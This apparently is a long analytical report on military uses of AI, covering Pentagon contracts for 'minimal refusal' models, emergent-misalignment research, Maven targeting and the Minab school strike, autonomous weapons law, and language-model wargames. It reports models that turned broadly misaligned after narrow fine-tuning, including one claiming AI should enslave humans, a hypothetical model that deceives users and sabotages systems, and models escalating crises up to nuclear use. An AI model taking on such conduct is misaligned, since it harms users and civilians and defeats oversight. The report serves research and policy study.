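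OpenAI says it does not provide "guardrails-off" or non-safety-trained models for classified networks, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. This rules out a model with no safety training, but it would still allow one that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

Albergotti does not say which restrictions Google and xAI removed. The companies may only have let their models discuss weapons more freely, or they may have removed most of the limits. Grok for Government, the version on GenAI.mil, is for tasks such as market research and supply-chain management, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Looser limits would seldom matter in that kind of work. FitzGerald and colleagues tested none of these government versions, so their results don't measure how much the adaptations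 changed the models.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A Pentagon contract document labelled P00003, which expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, required OpenAI to deliver, among other things, the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", but does not specify which requests they should stop refusing. The Intercept obtained the document through its Freedom of Information lawsuit and reported on it in September 2026.

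OpenAI maintains that this was only a draft, and its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the department had removed the wording when the company objected. Government accounts changed several times:

- The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.
- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and asked for more time.
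- Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that it might be a draft but was unsure. He promised a full explanation and then stopped answering.
- Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.
- A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

OpenAI's explanation implies that the department wanted a model with minimal refusals. It is less clear whether the company ever accepted the wording. OpenAI and the government signed a paper on 6 February showing that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003, but this may have been a different draft. Bliss's statement covers only active contracts. The 27 February update for classified networks has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text.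 Either side could settle the question by publishing the signed version. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives the company a reason to be wary of the outlet but doesn't explain why the government kept changing its account.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean no more refusals than necessary, in which case OpenAI would be doing roughly what Anthropic advertises for Claude Gov. A contract that listed which refusals had to remain would make clear which meaning is correct.

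### What fine-tuning can change besides its target

When a developer fine-tunes a model to change one behaviour, others can change too, because the same weights produce them all. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example in a paper released in 2025 and published in Nature in January 2026. They found that training models on a narrow task made them behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect they called emergent misalignment. It occurred in several models, including GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model from Alibaba, according to Nature Asia.

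Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. Nature Asia reports that the fine-tuned model did so more than 80 percent of the time, while the original rarely did. They then asked both models a selected set of questions unrelated to code. About 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers and users would want, compared with none of the original's. The fine-tuned model's philosophical reflections included the claim that AI should enslave humans, and its answers to other questions sometimes included harmful or violent advice.

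In control experiments, the apparent purpose of the training examples seemed to matter. When Betley and colleagues rewrote the examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the bad behaviour no longer spread beyond the training task. Models trained to accept harmful requests also behaved differently from those trained on insecure code. Training a model to behave badly in one task may reinforce bad behaviour generally, but how the behaviour spreads remains unclear.

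Other researchers have produced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on bad medical advice and reckless sports tips had a similar effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a fine-tuned model may answer some questions badly and others normally. A tester with a short list of questions could therefore miss the problem.

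Emergent misalignment seems fairly easy to prevent or reverse, at least in the laboratory. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice but not after training on correct advice in the same fields. After training on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used a larger test of 240 questions and found that a model could learn the narrow task without becoming misaligned if training stopped early enough. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing general safety examples into the training data also helps, but it calls for better evaluation than a single language model acting as judge.

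None of these experiments tested military tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* describes a hypothetical defence ministry that trains a model to refuse less and accidentally gets one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. But a ministry would presumably train its model on correct answers to legitimate questions, which are more like the harmless controls than the bad medical advice. The experiments therefore don't show that learning to discuss artillery makes a model malicious.

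The comparison depends on a guess about the training data, which the public can't see. Examples that taught a model to give false legal justifications for strikes, for instance, would be closer to the harmful sets. The experiments still support the conclusion that whoever adapts a model should retest it afterwards, on civilian subjects as well as military ones.

FitzGerald and colleagues provide some evidence on side effects in an actual military model, EdgeRunner 20B, which is a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b tuned for military work. It refused 96.7 percent of the veterans' questions, against 97.0 percent for the original, so the military tuning had hardly affected its refusals. When the researchers altered the model to refuse less, it answered 69.5 percent of the questions, up from 3 percent. Its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent, and its score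 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 13 percent. Raising the answer rate to about 93 percent lowered its scores on the other military tasks by 14 percent. These tests show that a more compliant model can be less accurate, which should worry even an officer who has no objection to the compliance. The researchers did not test whether the altered model became misaligned.

### Who tests military models, and against what standard

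Developers test their own models before selling them. According to a former defence official cited by Military Times, a model also needs security testing before it can be added to GenAI.mil, involving the National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks. Like the Impact Levels, the department's testing covers security, not the quality of a model's military advice.

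The Pentagon has been vague about how it tests AI models. In 2025 a reporter asked its AI office whether it had vetted the models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI before awarding their contracts. An official replied that the department would assess risks and opportunities during the prototype work and was following "risk management practices", according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official should have said that the office would work with the companies on testing. In his view, operational use requires both the companies' results and the government's own tests. He added that the government could do much more if it had the model weights, but Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it did not share them.

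Khlaaf objected that proper evaluation usually takes much longer than these contracts had allowed. The department could answer that prototypes are meant to reveal faults before anyone depends on them, but she argued that even experiments carry risks. For instance, if the military fine-tunes a model on sensitive data, an outsider may recover some of it from the model's answers.

The testing standard a model must meet depends on how it is used. According to Outlook Business, Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. The directive does not obviously cover a model that summarises intercepts for an analyst, although a bad summary could lead to a strike on the wrong people.

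Johns and colleagues propose *ARMOR 2025* as a minimum test for procurement. The best models they tested got about 95 percent of the questions right and the worst about 81 percent. Results were weaker on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. A model that fails such a test should not advise anyone on the use of force. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is fit to advise, because choosing the right rule from three options is easier than noticing that a target may be a clinic. Johns and colleagues also warn that the test leaves out deception, uncertain sensor data and long-term planning.

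Test results also go out of date when someone changes the system. In July 2025 xAI's Grok publicly praised Hitler after its developers changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every request. Khlaaf used the incident to argue that a company can push its model towards a particular view. The incident also shows that a model's behaviour can change quickly without retraining. A ministry that approves a model therefore has to know about every later change, including changes to hidden instructions, and decide which ones require new tests.

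### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to advise the defence secretary on weapons tests, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The armed services run the tests and write the first evaluations. The office reviews their plans and publishes its own assessment, which may contradict theirs.

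In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, so the order removed nearly two-thirds of the civilians. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) describes the abolished functions as redundant or not required by law and estimates savings of more than $300 million a year.

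Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts to the Pentagon's test office dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that a smaller office can oversee fewer programmes and that faulty weapons will cost more than the cuts save.

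A former senior defence official disagreed, saying in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that equipment was unlikely to become less safe because the services still had strong testing organisations. The official thought a change in testing standards would be more worrying, but the order did not seem to include one.

This defence is fair for trucks and artillery, which the services have tested for generations. They have far less experience with language models, so a second opinion is more useful there. But the office deals mainly with major weapons systems, so the cuts probably matter more for AI that guides those systems or selects their targets than for a chatbot that drafts memos.

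### What classification hides

Outside researchers can't test Claude Gov or the versions of other models on classified networks because they have no access to them. They also can't see what data the developers used to adapt those models or how well the models did in government tests. Even some published research is hard to check. FitzGerald and colleagues keep their tests of military skill private for national security reasons, though members of the US military and civil servants may ask to audit them. The researchers released a set of refusal questions written by a language model, but not the 221 written by veterans.

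One argument for secret testing is that cleared testers have access to material outsiders will never see. They can test a model on real intercepts in the dialects an enemy uses, output from actual sensors and deceptions that intelligence agencies have observed. A university team has to invent its scenarios, and may end up with questions like those that Johns and colleagues wrote, which are clear and easy to mark but very different from battlefield situations. Cleared testers are probably better judges of whether a model works in war, provided that there are enough of them.

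Military testers are worse placed to judge whether a model would help their own superiors abuse it. If a ministry wants a model that never refuses, its testers may record a refusal of an unlawful order as a fault for the developer to fix. Cleared outsiders who report to Congress or a court would have less reason to treat a refusal that way. The department could also publish more about its testing methods without revealing a model's weaknesses. For example, it could disclose whether its tests include unlawful orders and whether a model passes by obeying or refusing them. Shanahan said that when he ran the AI centre he kept sensitive details from reporters but felt he owed the public an account of how it tested its systems.

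## AI in targeting and in autonomous weapons

The main American system for choosing and planning strikes is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-footage programme that Google's employees protested against in 2018. Maven is a decision-support system, so people approve the targets it proposes, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack without approval. The best-documented disaster so far, at a school in Iran, happened with people involved at every stage, although campaigners and diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons.

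### How Maven turns data into a strike

Armed forces call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". With Maven it runs roughly as follows:

1. Maven gathers data. It combines more than 150 inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Some of this will be out of date.
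2. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like launchers, vehicles or other military equipment. It may miss a camouflaged launcher or take a tractor for one.
3. Maven or an analyst nominates targets. Fixed sites usually come from a database kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which every site has a number and an agency responsible for updating its record. Maven suggests which sites to strike, supplies coordinates, ranks the sites by importance and recommends weapons. If a record is wrong, the nomination will be wrong too.
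4. People vet the list. Military lawyers review it, and a three-star commander usually approves it, as a former senior defence official told the Washington Post in a story carried as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Reviewers may have too little time, or may rely on the same faulty record.
5. A crew fires at the coordinates. A missile can miss, but one that works perfectly will also hit the wrong building if the coordinates are for the wrong building.
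6. Analysts, helped by AI, assess the damage and decide whether to strike again. If they check only whether the building collapsed, they will count a destroyed school as a success.

The only public accuracy figures for the second step are old, and the software may have improved since. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures also don't distinguish between missing a launcher, which loses an opportunity, and mistaking a tractor for one, which can kill a farmer.

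Language models are used mainly at the third step, but it is unclear what they do there. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents and passes the results to Maven. Military Times describes a larger role for Claude, ranking targets and drafting a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The Washington Post's sources credited the suggestions to Maven, which uses Claude among other tools, so some accounts may be using the model's name for the whole system. A government version of Grok also ran inside Maven during the war.

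The difference matters because each task can go wrong differently. If a model that summarises documents leaves out the one page that mentions a school, the officer has no sign of the omission. If a model drafts the legal justification for a strike, the lawyer only has to review the case instead of building it, and may not check it carefully when in a hurry.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israeli forces were using AI to select targets in Gaza more than two years before the Iran war. Most of the public evidence comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist who interviewed anonymous intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, had already praised the army's target-producing software in an interview, saying it generated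 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. The army acknowledges using the Gospel but says analysts check its recommendations.

Lavender proposes people as targets instead of buildings. In April 2024 Abraham reported, citing six officers, that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Its developers trained it on data about known militants, and it looked for similar features, such as changing phones often, in everyone else. Nothing in his account suggests that a language model was involved.

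According to Abraham's sources, officers checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 percent had links to militant groups, and then began to rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

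If those figures are right, the arithmetic is simple:

people wrongly marked = 37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

total review time = 37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each name could finish the reviews in less than three eight-hour shifts. If they spent ten minutes on each name, they would need about 77 shifts, or eleven weeks without a day off. An army could manage the longer reviews by assigning more officers, so the 20-second reviews would reflect a choice about speed and staffing more than a technical limit.

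The 3,700 are people wrongly marked, not people wrongly killed, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. But the check Abraham's source described, that the target was male, would have caught few of the mistakes. The people wrongly marked included police officers, relatives of militants and people using a militant's old phone, and many of them were men.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. A database that combines records and scores people could fit both accounts. They conflict over whether officers examined the names or approved them because of the score, and outsiders can't settle that without the army's logs. Defenders of such systems can fairly ask how many mistakes officers would make without them, but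 nobody has published an error rate for lists that Israeli analysts compiled by hand.

### The pace of the Iran war

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), the total had reportedly reached 13,000 by 6 April, or roughly 340 a day. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes.

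AI does not fully explain that pace. The Israeli army said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites beforehand, and the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI helped his staff sift data but that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

The military case for speed is reasonable. Two people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that it had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which presumably saved American and Israeli lives. But Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers nine months later. Maven can rank a thousand sites by importance, but the ranking doesn't show whether destroying them will end the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argued in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders had "conflated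 speed/scale with military victory".

### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, and investigators at Bellingcat authenticated a video of one striking next to the school, as ProPublica recounts. A preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, although the government has not publicly accepted that finding.

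The building was a school. It stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. The school had a website and was active on social media.

Much of what is known about how the school became a target comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg (carried by the Los Angeles Times). They said an American analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site kept its military classification. Staff fed the site's record into Maven with many others, and the school emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

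The officials also blamed overreliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they did. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

In Bloomberg's account, people trusted software to warn them. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true if the alerts concerned only the age of a record and staff expected Maven to detect changes on the ground, but nobody has confirmed that.

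No public evidence shows that Claude or any other language model processed the Minab record. Amodei said Anthropic did not know how the military had used Claude, so the question remains open. In the same interview he said he thought the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision", but The Next Web points out that he couldn't know this without knowing how the model was used. He may have been relying on the military's general assurances, as a supplier without access to the logs must.

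Albergotti's sources blame human analysts. They think AI might even have prevented the strike, because software that compares satellite images could have detected the new walls, and an internet search would have found the school. Their account is plausible, because the compound had probably been on American target lists for years, so Maven is unlikely to have discovered it.

But that doesn't clear the AI-driven process of blame. Planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, according to The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, and confidence in the site's military classification stayed high from one stage to the next. Adding reviewers helps only if they have different information. Suppose four reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a target is a school. If they work independently, the chance that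 all four miss it is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. If they all read the same wrong record, they will tend to miss it together, and that chance could be close to 50 percent.

The Pentagon's separate teams of specialists in preventing civilian harm might have provided that independent look. They mapped the civilians around a target and suggested less risky ways to strike it. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut those teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Their review had become routine in recent years, but commanders decided to leave them out of the planning, and none of them reviewed the Minab site. It is uncertain whether they would have caught the error.

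Minab looks like an error rather than malevolent use under the test in this report's opening section. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school, and there is no public sign that anyone wanted to destroy a school. An error can still be unlawful, because the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so at Minab, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer quoted in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, noted that haste is harder to excuse when a country chooses when to start a war and has planned its targets in advance.

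The Pentagon's findings could resolve much of this. According to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the investigation had been nearly complete for months when Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says these functions have already caught some anomalies. The change is sensible, but it also gives staff much more reason to expect a warning when the intelligence is flawed, which could be dangerous if Maven misses a problem.

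### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. People may follow bad recommendations, or they may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. If Bloomberg's sources are right about what staff expected of Maven, Minab involved the second kind of mistake.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do tasks in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only their instruments. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed about 3 percent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although their instruments showed it was wrong.

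In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants answered, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's trust in AI also influenced whether they switched.

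The result about people with a little knowledge is worrying for an armed force that has just given AI tools to millions of staff. A short training course could make officers trust a system more without teaching them when it fails, though the experiment did not test training.

In a 2024 paper, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to the one an officer faces. In two experiments with more than 500 people in total, participants saw a rapid series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice carried no useful information. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

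The participants in these experiments were students and members of the public. Trained targeting staff may do better, but they may also be more tired and under more pressure to agree. Nobody has published a comparable test of officers using Maven.

Deferring to the machine does the most damage when the person is more accurate. On the 2024 figures, an analyst who was right 84 percent of the time and began to accept every Maven identification would be right 60 percent of the time. If the software were more accurate than the analyst, deferring to it would improve the results. An army therefore needs to measure how often each is right. It could ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the machine's, or include known schools and clinics in practice target lists and count how many the reviewers approve. A unit that approved most of the schools would not be providing useful human oversight,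 whatever its procedures required.

### Directive 3000.09 and the drones in Ukraine

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The version in force in spring 2026 dated from January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. A supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. An unsupervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has activated it.

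The directive does not ban any of these, but it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon goes into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give both approvals, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need", and a recent law requires the department to tell Congress when that happens. Developers must also test the weapon against realistic opponents and test it again if its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning.

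The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each attack. US officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term. A commander might exercise enough judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release the weapon.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, apparently including Maven. It would therefore require several of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve a drone that picks its own targets, but not software that proposes a thousand targets for hurried approval.

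Autonomous software in Ukrainian drones usually controls only the last few hundred metres of the flight, after a pilot has picked the target. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That improvement gives the Ukrainian and Russian armies a strong reason to adopt autonomous navigation, even if neither wants software to choose whom to kill.

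Finding targets is harder. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Russia may be trying it anyway. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined captured drones, but it has an interest in making Russian weapons seem alarming, and examining a drone can't show how often operators let the software choose targets. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that, for autonomous weapons in general, public information often doesn't reveal how far a person was involved in a particular attack.

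### Accuracy, accountability and dignity

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that these weapons could be more accurate than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made this case, pointing out that a machine doesn't panic, seek revenge or shoot first to protect itself. Albergotti compares such weapons to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, though each accident attracts more attention.

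The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, because an enemy will look for whatever the software gets wrong, while other drivers don't disguise themselves to fool the car. Copies of the same software also share the same flaws. If one drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, a thousand drones with the same software may do so on the same day, whereas soldiers make different mistakes from one another. Besides recognising objects, an attacker has to judge whether a soldier is surrendering and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

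These problems are much smaller for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open water, where there are few civilians and a human would react too slowly. So the argument from accuracy supports some autonomous weapons and counts against others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is most concerned about weapons whose effects nobody can predict, because a commander can't judge the risk to civilians without knowing roughly what the weapon will hit, when and where.

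The philosopher Robert Sparrow made an influential argument about accountability in 2007. It runs roughly as follows:

1. For a war to be fought justly, someone must be responsible for each wrongful death.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, its programmers may not be to blame, because they could not foresee what it would do.
3. The commander may not be to blame either, because the weapon chose the target.
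4. A machine can't be held responsible, since punishing it means nothing.
5. So nobody may be responsible, and armies should not use such weapons.

The third premise is the weakest. We hold people responsible for releasing dangerous things they can't control, and that includes a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that software can log what it detected and why it fired, which would make an inquiry easier. Sparrow's argument is stronger when a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody could have expected, although an army faces much the same difficulty when a conventional missile malfunctions.

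Minab complicates the argument for both sides. People approved the targets there, but nine months later the public still did not know who had approved the school. Requiring a human decision doesn't ensure that anyone is held accountable for it. But because people approved the targets, investigators have particular people to question, and they might have none if software had chosen the school by itself.

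The argument from dignity would apply even if autonomous weapons made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person killed by software because of a pattern in its sensor data is treated as an object, and nobody has considered whether that person should die. Critics reply that a soldier killed by an artillery shell fired from 30 kilometres away gets no more consideration, and that the families of the dead would probably prefer whichever weapon kills fewer people.

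Both replies have some force, though the gunner's commander at least decided to kill the people in that place. The dignity argument doesn't apply when software attacks an unmanned drone or a missile, which helps to explain why the main campaigns don't want to ban all autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

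### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

By 2026 a group of government experts had settled many elements of a possible agreement, but not whether it would be legally binding. In a draft from March, the group's chair described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system like Lavender or Maven would fall outside that definition as long as an officer approves each target, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds. The US delegation objected to the phrase "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment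 and care" instead. Other delegations thought this too weak, because an officer can act in good faith and with care while knowing very little about what the weapon will do.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November, after all-night negotiations, without a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on one. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections had forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that Ukraine was among the countries that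 supported or could accept a new protocol, so a government that relies on drones doesn't necessarily oppose limits.

The conference compromised by giving the experts two years to develop an "instrument", the diplomatic term for any kind of formal agreement, and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only elements of a possible instrument. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one. Any country that opposed binding rules in 2026 can still block them in 2028.

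States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions went outside the convention, and both bans became treaties although the United States and Russia never joined.

The landmine treaty also shows how such a ban can weaken. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine because they wanted mines to defend their borders. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure and be harder to verify. Inspectors can find a stockpile of mines, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

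## Escalation in crises and racing between states

The strike on the school at Minab hit the wrong building in a war that had already begun. AI could also help to start or widen a war without anyone intending it. A leader might take advice from a model that tends to favour force, so that each round of a crisis escalates it a little further. A state that fears falling behind might also field systems it has not properly tested. Almost all the evidence on these risks is indirect, because researchers have studied bad advice mainly by having AI models play simulated crises, and rushed deployment mainly with mathematical models.

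### Early crisis games

Armed forces have long rehearsed crises with wargames, in which people play the leaders on each side. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave those roles to language models. Each game covered 14 simulated days and had eight fictional countries, loosely based on real ones and all played by the same model. Each day a country could pick from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral situation.

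Every action earned points: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none of their scores fell significantly over the 14 days. In the neutral games, GPT-3.5's daily score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat used nuclear weapons in about 0.2 percent of their actions in those games, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them. The raw GPT-4 used them in about 7 percent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

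A high score can reflect how many actions a country took more than how dangerous they were. In the neutral games, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points without any violence, while Llama 2 Chat averaged 4.4 despite some violence and a few nuclear strikes. Llama's score was lower largely because it took only about a third as many actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added human players for comparison. Its 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played advisers to the US president in a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game separately by simulating whole teams.

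GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. Some of the differences favoured restraint. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the new weapon pick targets.

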